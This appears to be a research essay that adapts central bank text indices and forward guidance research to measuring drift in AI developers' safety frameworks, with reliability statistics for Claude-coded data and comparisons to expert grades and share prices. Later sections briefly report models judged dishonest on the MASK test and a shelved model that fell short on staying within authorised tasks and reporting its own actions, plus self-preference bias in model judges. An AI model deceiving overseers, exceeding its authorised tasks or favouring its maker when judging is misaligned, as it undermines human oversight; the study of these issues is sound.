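| 4 August 2021 | 14 | 0 | 4 | +0.778 | +0.570 |
| 5 August 2026 | 8 | 2 | 9 | +0.316 | +0.232 |

The weights add information, since the two statements from 2017 are tied without them but January's is more dovish with them. However, the formula can give a statement a less hawkish score when the statement becomes more hawkish. Suppose a statement has ten hawkish phrases with an average weight of 0.70, and the committee adds a mildly hawkish phrase, with a weight of 0.20, to a neutral sentence. The average falls to 0.65, which lowers the score. Adding up a separate weight for each sentence would avoid this, and de Macedo Santos recommends reporting that version as a check.

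The guidance score is the direction of the next move (−1 for a cut, 0 for unclear, +1 for a rise) multiplied by how explicit the guidance is (0, 0.5 or 1). For August 2026 the direction was 0 and the explicitness 0.5, so the score was 0. Uncertainty was 3, the highest level. The committee was worried about inflation but had not indicated what it would do next, so anyone who saw only the tone score might have wrongly expected the committee to signal a rise.

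Multiplying the two parts of the guidance score loses some information, because vague guidance with no direction and an explicit promise to keep rates unchanged both score 0. The uncertainty score is also of limited use, since all 80 statements scored 2 or 3.

The main weakness is that de Macedo Santos had no hand-labelled sentences to test the model against, so nobody knows how accurate the scores are. The tone and guidance scores correlate at 0.72, but this does not validate either of them, because a language model produced both from the same texts.

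### The same design for a safety framework

The Brazilian design needs only a few changes to work on a safety framework. Tone becomes the balance between sentences that restrain the developer and sentences that give it latitude. Guidance becomes what the developer says it will do when a model has crossed a threshold but its safeguards are not ready. Its direction is +1 for holding the model back, 0 for unclear and −1 for going ahead. Uncertainty becomes how much doubt the developer expresses about its tests and the threats it describes.

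Explicitness needs a new definition. The Brazilian system gives 0.5 to any conditional guidance, but nearly every important rule in a safety framework is conditional. A better definition would give 1 if an outsider could tell what the developer must do once the condition is met, and 0.5 if the developer can choose its response.

Take this invented framework:

> "We test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. We require an outside review of the results. We keep model weights in a secure facility. If a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards are not ready, we will choose an appropriate response, which may include delaying release. Current tests cannot reliably show whether a model has crossed a threshold. We may adjust the thresholds as the science develops."

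The first three sentences count as restraint, the last as latitude and the other two as neutral. The unweighted tone is therefore (3 − 1) ÷ 6 = +0.33, which is cautious. The guidance score is 0 × 0.5 = 0, because the developer has not said whether it would hold the model back, which is the most important decision. The uncertainty score is perhaps 2, since the developer admits that its tests are unreliable.

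Now suppose the developer changes the fourth sentence to "If a model crosses a threshold and its safeguards are not ready, we will delay release until they are." Tone rises only from +0.33 to +0.50, because one sentence in six has changed, but guidance rises from 0 to +1, the highest possible score. In a real framework with hundreds of sentences, the same edit would hardly affect tone.

A guidance score would also detect Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which the trial word list missed. The score would fall from +1 to 0 or −1, depending on how the coder treated the required mitigations. Each threshold in a framework would need its own guidance score, because an average could hide a change like Meta's. The prompt should also include the whole document, because a statement in the introduction can weaken commitments that appear later.

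### How consistent the coding of safety frameworks is

The best evidence on how language models handle safety frameworks comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision*. A Claude model helped with the first coding of 710 rows, each covering one commitment in one revision, and Zhu then reviewed them. The rows record whether a change was material, what happened to the commitment, and whether the developer's account of the revision identified the change. A change is "announced" if the account makes clear what changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if it names only the commitment or the general subject, and "silent" if it does neither.

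Zhu measures consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

> alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 changes and disagree on 10. If each calls half of the changes material, chance would produce about 50 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 10/50 = 0.80. If each calls 95 of them material, chance would produce only about 9.5 disagreements, and alpha is slightly below zero. Ninety per cent agreement can therefore be well above chance or no better than chance, depending on how common each answer is. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

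Zhu ran three checks. In the first, the model that had done the initial coding repeated all 710 rows three times without seeing the earlier codes. In the second, new instances of the model recoded 249 disputed rows. In the third, two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of fifty rows. The table gives the alphas:

| Comparison | Material or not | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
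| Three repeat runs with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Recoding of disputed rows with Zhu's revised codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with Zhu's codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The coders agreed on 93% of those disputed rows. The figure was only 0.43 because almost all of the rows were material, which made chance agreement very high.

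The low scores for announcement status, 0.59 and 0.60, are more serious. They are below Krippendorff's minimum, and with only 33 relevant rows, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partially announced. When the coders only had to separate silent changes from the rest, they matched Zhu's codes 94% of the time. Zhu's finding that most changes weakened commitments is more reliable, because it depends on the first two columns.

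The two Claude models agreed with each other on announcement status (0.79, last row of the table) much more than either agreed with Zhu. They may have applied the rules more faithfully than Zhu did, or they may have misread the rules in the same way. The alphas don't show which explanation is right, and no human other than Zhu coded any of the rows.

Research on central banks has the same problem. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) reports that recent language models agreed strongly with one another about the tone of monetary policy news, with many correlations above 0.7, whether or not the prompt included examples. This agreement suggests that the models score consistently, but models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes.

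### Changes of prompt and model

Small technical changes to a model or its prompt can have large effects on accuracy. Gambacorta and colleagues found that the accuracy of a compressed version of Llama-3 70B fell from 71% with no examples in the prompt to 38% with five randomly chosen examples. With the same examples, the accuracy of a less compressed version fell only from 72% to 68%.

The choice of model can also change a study's conclusions. When Jones used the scores to explain the Reserve Bank of Australia's decisions, the previous policy statement's score was a significant predictor when Phi did the scoring but not when Llama did.

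A constant bias in a model's scores matters less for measuring drift than a change of model between documents. Jones's system tended to rate text as slightly more hawkish than Jones did, but if that error is the same in every document, it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from another. If a researcher scores a 2023 framework with one model and its 2026 successor with another, any difference in how the two models score becomes part of the apparent drift.

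A series of scores could easily mix results from several model versions by accident. The Brazilian system saves its old classifications and sends only new statements to the model, which saves money but can cause this problem. A researcher who tracks safety frameworks should record the exact model and prompt, and rescore every earlier version of the frameworks whenever either changes. Even this may not be possible with a commercial model, because the company can alter or withdraw it. Silva and colleagues give this as one reason for training their own model, which they can keep unchanged and share.

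### Documents the model has already seen

A language model may also have learned about a document before a researcher uses the model to score it. RoBERTa's training data ran to 2019, so Shah, Paturi and Chava worried that the model could have used later knowledge to classify earlier sentences. They retrained it on labelled sentences from 1996 to 2019 and tested it on sentences from 2020 to 2022, which it could not have seen. The F1 score was 0.71, the same as before.

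That result is less reassuring for safety frameworks, because the models that researchers use now are much newer. The training data of a late 2026 model probably include Anthropic's February 2026 policy and some of the criticism that the company had abandoned its promise to pause. When such a model compares the policy with the previous version, its output may reflect that criticism rather than the wording.

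Removing company names and dates would help, but a model might still recognise a distinctive term such as "ASL-3". A stronger test is to swap the two versions and tell the model that the newer one came first. A model that judges only the wording should reverse its answers, calling a commitment strengthened where it had called it weakened.

### Models that score their own maker

Zhu used Claude models to code the policies of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Researchers have found that language models can favour their own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines this self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge, and cites several earlier studies that looked for it.

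A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so bias is hard to separate from quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models that act as judges, first measures how much more a judge prefers answers from a related model than human judges do. It then subtracts the same gap for six unrelated judge models, in case language models in general overrate those answers. For one pairing within the Llama family, a bias of 5.2 points remained (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 7.8).

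Evidence about how models treat companies is more relevant to scoring safety policies than evidence about how they judge their own answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested how strongly models associated the names of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with "good". The models favoured the company linked to their own identity. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's model, the preference reversed, and the effects were large. The bias may be much smaller when a model applies detailed coding rules to a company's policy, because that task is very different from associating the company with "good".

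Zhu's results show no obvious leniency toward Anthropic. Of the changes to Anthropic's existing commitments, 88% weakened them, compared with 67% for the other developers. But nobody knows what share an unbiased coder would have found.

The *PRIMEAPE* method could help settle whether Claude models judge Anthropic's changes more leniently than other models do. Suppose human coders classify 80% of Anthropic's changes as weakenings, Claude models 72% and other companies' models 78%. The Claude models are 8 points below the humans and the other models 2 points below, so 6 points of leniency are specific to Claude. Zhu's data do not allow this calculation, because every model coder was a Claude model and no independent human coded the changes.

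### Correcting the errors with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher does not need a perfect model to get a reliable total. If people label a random sample of the same material, the researcher can estimate the model's average error and subtract it:

> corrected share = model's share for all the texts + (human share − model's share in the sample)

Suppose a model codes 5,000 changes and labels 75% of them as weakenings. A person then codes 100 of those changes, chosen at random, and labels 70 as weakenings, while the model labeled 76 of the same 100 that way. The model overstates weakening by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 75 − 6 = 69%.

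The hand-coded sample can also be used to calculate the estimate's margin of error. If the model and the person disagreed on 10 of the 100 changes, the margin is about 6 percentage points. Using the hand-coded sample alone, the estimate would be 70%, with a margin of about 9 points. Adding the model's scores therefore makes the estimate more precise, even though the model is biased, and the improvement is larger when the model and the person disagree less often.

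The researcher needs a new sample for each property, because a model that reliably identifies weakened commitments may still be poor at judging whether a developer announced them. The sample must also be random. Zhu re-examined 249 rows, but chose them because at least one of three repeat runs had disagreed with the original code. This excluded any row where the original code was wrong and all three runs repeated the mistake.

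## Testing scores against decisions, expert grades and prices

A hand-labelled sample can show that a language model codes a framework much as a person would, but not whether the score is related to how the developer behaves. Economists can test a central bank index by checking whether more hawkish scores precede higher interest rates and whether bond prices react when the bank's wording changes. Neither test works yet for AI developers, so researchers must rely on expert grades, compliance records, a few days of share prices, and some prominent cases where they can compare a company's conduct with its text.

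### Interest rates and bond prices

An index that predicts interest rates is useful only if it improves on investors' existing forecasts. Lucca and Trebbi therefore tested whether their scores for Federal Reserve statements added anything to the investors' forecasts implied by futures prices. The scores helped to predict short-term rates up to two years ahead. Lucca and Trebbi also used a Taylor rule, a formula that gives an interest rate based on inflation and the state of the economy. The scores carried information about both the rates the rule implied and the Federal Reserve's departures from them, so they were not just an indirect measure of the economy.

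Bond prices give a quicker check, but they respond to all kinds of news. To isolate the effect of Federal Reserve announcements, Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, measured price changes from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after it. On 4 September 1992, the government published a very weak employment report at 8:30 a.m., and investors learned at 11:30 that the Federal Reserve had cut rates. The cut looks like a surprise of 0.22 percentage points when measured over the whole day, but zero in the half-hour window, because investors had already guessed from the employment report that a cut was coming.

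The method also has to separate a decision from what investors expected. In June 2003 the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, but many investors had expected half a point. The cut therefore counts as a surprise increase of 0.13 points. The simplest version of the method relates such surprises to bond yields:

> change in yield = constant + β × surprise in the rate decision + other influences

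Gürkaynak and colleagues found that surprises about the current interest rate alone could not explain how markets moved. They also needed a second surprise, the "path" factor, which is the part of the change in investors' rate expectations for the next year that the current decision does not explain.

The announcement of 28 January 2004 shows why. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged, as investors expected, so the first surprise was zero. But it had previously said that its low-rate policy "can be maintained for a considerable period", and it now said only that it could be patient about ending that policy. Two-year bond yields rose by 0.20 percentage points and five-year yields by 0.25, the largest movements around any announcement in the data. Across all announcements from 1990 to 2004, the path factor accounts for 75% to 90% of the explainable movement in five- and ten-year yields.

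The path factor is based on prices, so a researcher can use it to test an index based on text. If the two move together in the same half hour, the index probably reflects how investors interpret the wording. Investors and the index could both be wrong about what the bank will do next, so the index should also predict later decisions.

### Twelve version pairs

Lucca and Trebbi call the Federal Reserve's statements an "almost-ideal" set of texts because the statements have a similar structure, go back many years and appear at fairly even intervals. Safety frameworks have none of these advantages, and developers' decisions about their models have no common scale like an interest rate.

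The small number of texts is an even bigger problem. Zhu traced twelve version pairs in the main analysis, while the Federal Reserve, with eight scheduled meetings a year, produces twelve statements in eighteen months. Suppose an index predicts whether a developer's next major decision will be more or less cautious than its last one. Guessing would be right half the time. With twelve predictions, at least ten would have to be correct to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. A guesser has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right and a 7% chance of getting at least nine. With eighty predictions, or ten years of Federal Reserve meetings, 48 correct would be enough.

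A small sample can also make a good index look useless. An index that is right 70% of the time has about a 25% chance of getting at least 10 out of 12 right, but a 98% chance of getting at least 48 out of 80 right.

This arithmetic makes the evidence in both fields look stronger than it is, because it treats the cases as independent. Interest rates rise and fall in long cycles, so neighbouring meetings are parts of the same episode. Four of the seven AI developers that Zhu traced contribute only one version pair each, so nobody can check whether their conduct follows the score over time.

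### Expert grades

Expert grades are easier to obtain. Stelling and colleagues graded each framework against their 65 criteria on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, and gave lower scores for discretionary language such as "we may consider". In the March 2026 version of their study, the median framework scores 18%, and a developer that matched the best existing score on every criterion would get 51%.

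If a text index ranks the frameworks in the same order as these grades, it is probably picking up what careful readers notice. But the graders read the same documents and penalise some of the same words, so agreement is weak evidence of how developers behave. Stelling and colleagues also assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a developer could score well for defining a threshold that is much too high.

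The *AI Safety Index* covers more than documents. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, only 4 of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The rest cover subjects such as risk assessment, governance and the harm that current models cause. The table compares both sets of grades with the balance of strengthened and weakened commitments calculated earlier from Zhu's data, leaving out additions:

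| Developer | Score on the 65 criteria | Index grade for frameworks | Index score overall (maximum 4.3) | Balance of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 | −0.76 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | −0.88 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 | +0.08 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | −0.15 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The graders largely agree, except on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Their grades do not match the balance of changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades but the most negative balances. Across the seven developers Zhu traced, the rank correlation between the balance and the score on the 65 criteria is −0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation is the same if additions are counted as strengthenings.

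Seven developers are too few to establish a negative relationship between the grades and the balance. Such a relationship could also arise because a company with a detailed framework has more commitments to weaken. Each grade describes a single version, while the balance measures change between versions, so a fairer test would compare the balance with changes in the grades.

Stelling and colleagues provide two such changes, because xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed the evidence it would use to keep its safety case up to date, including attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 referred only to "post-market monitoring", and Google DeepMind's score for monitoring its safeguards fell to 75%, which was still the highest of any developer. A good drift index should fall for both companies'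 revisions, but almost any index would. Anthropic's version 3.0 would be a more interesting test, but it came out after the assessment period closed.

The *AI Safety Index* has gone through several editions, so its grades can also be compared over time. Anthropic scored 2.64 in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and 2.66 a year later, although it had dropped its unilateral pause commitment in between. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers did notice that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. But the overall score covers so many other subjects that even a change this important can have little visible effect on it.

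Meaningless matches are also easy to find. Between the winter 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's overall grade rose and OpenAI's fell, as their balances would predict. But OpenAI made its only labelled revision in April 2025, before either edition, so it is a poor explanation for the fall.

Missing information may affect the grades too. Five of the nine companies completed the institute's survey, and the four that did not respond (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. They may be less careful than the others, or the reviewers may have known less about them. Axios notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

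### Compliance records

Compliance studies come closer to measuring what companies do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024.

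The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues later published. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. All sixteen companies had signed essentially the same text, so wording cannot explain this gap of 70 percentage points, and any text index would have given them all the same score.

But some of the gap has little to do with keeping promises. Apple did not sign until July 2024, a year after the first companies. More importantly, Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit if they found no public evidence, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' weights, but a company might reasonably keep quiet about its security, and some of the eleven largely don't develop models. The study therefore measures how well companies publicly documented their compliance,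 which is probably related to compliance but not the same thing.

The Midas Project (2025) used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to assess whether companies had kept their Seoul summit pledges. It found that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short of some part of the pledge by February 2025, when the frameworks were due. The central promise was to publish a framework, so a tracker of this kind works well for finding companies that published nothing or left something out, but less well for checking whether companies followed the frameworks they published.

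### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which gave researchers a market price for a company that mainly develops frontier models and has often revised its safety framework. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for much longer, but they earn most of their money from other businesses, so the effect of a change in a safety framework would be hard to detect in their share prices.

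The first opportunity came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They closed up 15.9%, at $106.45 (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

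Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but they may still have moved the price, so the gain does not show that investors welcomed the delay. The change between Friday's close and Monday's opening covers both the rumours and the announcement, just as the daily figure for September 1992 covers both the employment report and the rate cut. More than half of the day's gain came after the market had opened, whereas in the June 2003 example interest rate futures had adjusted within about five minutes.

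Even with a clean half-hour window, it is unclear which way a developer's share price should move. Short-term yields should rise after an unexpectedly hawkish statement, but a stricter safety policy might lower the share price by delaying revenue, or raise it by making accidents and new regulation less likely. Unless the researcher commits to one of these predictions in advance, almost any movement will seem to confirm the index.

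The delay was also a decision about a model, not a revision of the framework. Anthropic last revised its framework in July, four months before the listing, so no change to the framework can yet be tested against the company's share price.

### Firm wording and a disputed release

xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, published in August 2025, was one of the most precise rules in any framework. A week later, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, argues that losing control of a model is if anything a greater risk when it carries out tasks by itself. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the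 limit at 49%.

The rule would score high on both obligation and precision, but it did not stop the release. Even if xAI was right about the exemption, those scores would be too high, because they would be based on reading the rule as covering every model.

Outsiders could find the discrepancy only because xAI had published a number. xAI has since removed the figure, so a similar release today would be much harder to challenge. This biases any record of broken commitments, because a developer with vague rules will have few detectable breaches. A researcher could wrongly conclude that precise frameworks go with worse behaviour.

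Gallagher describes two other disputes in which the question was whether a rule applied:

- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Critics said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.
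- In the same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations covered the update, then added that it had carried out more.

Neither dispute was about the verbs, so an obligation score would not have predicted them. A precision score might have, if the coder had checked exactly which models each rule covered.

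### Loose wording and cautious decisions

OpenAI has the most negative balance of any developer in Zhu's data, but it has repeatedly held models back. Chief executive Sam Altman said in July that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

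In September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, explains that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported what it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

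Anthropic's delay contrasts even more sharply with the text of its framework. In February the company abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally, but in November it delayed a model unilaterally. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". An index based on the framework would have shown less restraint in February and no change in November.

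This evidence is stronger if the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished training a group of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices. Nolan reports that these include moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei says six weeks is a substantial delay when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic would otherwise have done, but the transfers make it less likely that the announcement was only for show.

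These cases show that firm wording doesn't guarantee restraint, and that developers sometimes hold back even when their wording is weaker. They don't show that wording and conduct are unrelated, because these are the cases that attracted attention, and even an index that predicted conduct correctly most of the time would produce a few striking failures. Journalists also tend to hear about a delay only when the company announces it, so nobody knows how many models other developers have quietly held back.

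More capable models might also cause both the looser wording and the delays. As models approach dangerous thresholds, a developer has more reason to loosen rules that would force it to stop, and more occasions when stopping seems wise. Weak texts and cautious decisions would then appear together even if firmer texts did make developers more careful. Economists can control for inflation and growth when they test an index, but there is no comparable public measure of how dangerous each developer's unreleased models are.

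Caution is also less useful to outsiders when they could not have predicted it from the framework. After Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. By that standard, Anthropic's delay reflects well on its conduct but not on its framework.

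A better test would start before the outcome is known. Whenever a developer publishes a new version, a researcher could list the rules that outsiders can check, such as when the developer must run an evaluation or publish its results. The researcher could then record whether each later release followed them, including uneventful releases that get little attention. Seven developers that each released six models a year, with five checkable rules per release, would provide 210 observations annually. These would give a much better estimate of how often developers follow their own rules. They would be less help in testing whether stronger wording makes developers do so, because they would still come from only seven companies and a handful of texts.

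## What forward guidance research shows about promises and credibility

A published promise affects people's decisions only if they believe it. Many central banks responded to the 2008 financial crisis by announcing what they would do with interest rates months or years ahead, a practice called forward guidance, so they have had to work out when people will believe such promises. Some kept to their guidance and others dropped it early. By 2026 the heads of the European Central Bank and the Bank of England were both warning that central banks can easily get trapped by such statements.

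### Why people discount a useful promise

Suppose an economy is in a slump and the central bank has already cut its interest rate to zero. The bank expects a recovery next year, when the right rate would be 2%. If it can persuade people that it will keep the rate at zero next year anyway, long-term loans become cheaper now, and households and companies spend more while the economy needs it. Say this benefit is worth 10, and the unwanted inflation from keeping the rate too low next year does 4 worth of harm. The promise is worth making because it has a net benefit of 6.

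Next year, however, the slump is over and the bank has already had the benefit. It would lose 4 by keeping the promise and nothing by breaking it, so it raises the rate. People can work this out in advance, so they ignore the promise, nobody borrows more, and the bank gets 0 instead of 6. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

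*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) compares the bank to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Central banks can't bind themselves this way, so they have to rely on their reputation for honesty. In the example, if breaking the promise would also mean a loss of 6 in trust, the bank will accept the loss of 4 from keeping it, so people can believe the promise.

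Now add a 20% chance that inflation surges next year, in which case keeping the rate at zero would cost 20 instead of 4. The bank would rather lose 6 in trust than 20, so people expect it to keep the promise only four times out of five, and the benefit today falls to 8. The bank could instead add an escape clause and promise to keep the rate at zero unless inflation surges. The table compares these choices with a promise that the bank somehow cannot break:

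| Promise | Benefit today | Expected cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional and unbreakable | 10 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Unconditional, but broken in a surge | 8 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 | 3.6 |
| With an escape clause | 8 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 4.8 |

The unbreakable promise is the most credible but performs worst. The promise with an escape clause performs best because the clause doesn't add to people's doubts, and it protects the central bank's reputation if inflation surges. But this works only if people notice the clause and can check whether inflation has surged. If the bank alone decides, it can claim a surge whenever the promise becomes inconvenient, and people will discount the promise again.

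Economists have also built models of central banks whose promises people only partly believe. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2007), Schaumburg and Tambalotti assumed that the public knows the central bank has a fixed chance of breaking its plan in each period. They found that the bank gets most of the benefit of commitment even when its credibility is fairly low. Their model left out the lower limit on interest rates, which is the main reason central banks have made promises about future rates.

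In *Imperfect Credibility and the Zero Lower Bound* (2012), Bodenstein, Hebden and Nunes found that a promise to keep rates low for a long time is not necessarily a sign of high credibility. The reason may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a central bank wants people to expect next year's rate to be one percentage point lower. If they fully believe the bank, it can promise one point. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it will follow through, it has to promise two. A sweeping promise can therefore come from an institution that expects people to doubt it.

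### Forecasts and promises

Many central bank statements about future interest rates are forecasts rather than promises. Campbell and colleagues introduced the terms Delphic and Odyssean guidance for the two kinds. In Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, a central bank forecasts the economy and what it will probably do in response. In Odyssean guidance, it publicly commits itself to a future action. A statement that rates will stay low is Odyssean if it commits the bank to keeping them low for longer than its usual response to the economy would require.

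It can be hard to tell whether a central bank has given a promise or a forecast. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve said it expected rates to stay exceptionally low "for some time". It changed this to "an extended period" in March 2009, to at least mid-2013 in August 2011, and to late 2014 in January 2012. Campbell and colleagues point out that "late 2014" could be a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner, or a forecast that the economy would still be weak. One of them, Charles Evans, attended meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, but they deliberately approached the question as researchers with only public information would.

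Reading the statement as a promise of cheap credit during a recovery gives people a reason to invest, while reading it as a forecast of three more bad years gives them a reason to cut spending. A central bank that wants to encourage people could therefore discourage them if they take its promise as a forecast.

### Telling them apart in the data

Researchers can't observe what a committee intended, so they study how people reacted. Campbell and colleagues looked at surveys of professional forecasters from February 1994 to June 2007. If investors had taken an unexpected signal of higher rates as a pure change in policy, forecasters should have predicted more unemployment and less inflation, because higher rates slow the economy. Instead, they predicted less unemployment and more inflation. Evidently they thought the Federal Reserve had seen signs of a stronger economy and was telling them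 about it. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) later attributed these reactions almost entirely to Delphic guidance. But much of the movement in rate expectations on announcement days remained unexplained, so some of it may have been Odyssean.

In *Delphic and Odyssean Monetary Policy Shocks*, Andrade and Ferroni separated the two kinds of news in the ECB's announcements. They used contract prices to infer the interest rates and inflation that investors expected, and measured how both expectations changed around each announcement. They treated the news as mainly Delphic if both fell, since investors had apparently become more pessimistic, and as mainly Odyssean if expected rates fell but expected inflation rose.

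Other prices supported this interpretation. Share prices fell when the ECB gave Delphic news of lower rates and rose when the news was Odyssean. Companies' borrowing costs fell by more than risk-free rates after Odyssean news but by less after Delphic news, which suggests that Delphic news made lenders think more companies might default. The method also explains why ECB announcements often moved interest rates a lot but barely moved share prices or expected inflation. Both kinds of news push rates in the same direction, but their effects on share prices and expected inflation nearly cancel out.

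Andrade and Ferroni's method measures what investors believed, which may differ from what the bank meant. It also can't show that a promise changed the bank's behaviour. Campbell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007, investors' forecasts of the Federal Reserve's rate a year ahead typically differed by only 0.09 percentage points from a simple rule's predictions. They note that a commitment to follow the rule would produce exactly the same record, but that the record need not reflect one. An institution that always does what it would have done anyway appears to keep its word, but its record doesn't show whether it would keep a promise it had reason to break.

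### Five promises about interest rates

Between 2009 and 2021, five central banks gave guidance that they could later have been accused of breaking:

| Central bank | Rates would stay low until | First rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada, April 2009 | the end of June 2010, depending on inflation | June 2010 |
| Federal Reserve, December 2012 | unemployment fell to 6.5% or lower, provided inflation was under control | December 2015 |
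| Bank of England, August 2013 | unemployment fell to 7%, with three exceptions | November 2017 |
| Reserve Bank of Australia, February 2021 | inflation was lastingly on target, which it did not expect before 2024 | May 2022 |
| ECB, July 2021 | it forecast that inflation would reach 2% and stay there | July 2022 |

The Bank of Canada cut its rate from 0.5% to 0.25% and announced that, "conditional on the inflation outlook", it "commits to hold current policy rate" through June 2010, as Econs' *Odysseus, Oracle, and Central banks* recounts. That wording came from the headline of the bank's press release. In the text below it, the bank said only that the rate could be expected to stay unchanged. The economy then recovered faster than the bank had forecast, and in April 2010 the bank dropped the commitment. It raised the rate on 1 June, four weeks before the date it had given. This did the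 bank little harm, since it had stated its condition at the start, warned people before acting, and nearly reached the date.

**The United States.** Evans had proposed that the Federal Reserve keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. In December 2012 the Fed, which had been giving dates without such conditions, replaced its latest one, mid-2015, with a version of his rule that had lower thresholds. *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, by Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson, quotes the new wording, under which near-zero rates would be justified "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5% and inflation one to two years ahead was forecast at no more than 2.5%.

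The words "at least" meant that reaching the threshold would allow a rate rise but not require one. Unemployment fell faster than the committee had expected, and in March 2014, with the rate at 6.7%, it replaced the number with a general description of the labour market. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. The Federal Reserve did not break its promise, but investors could not use the threshold to predict policy during the twenty months after unemployment fell below 6.5%.

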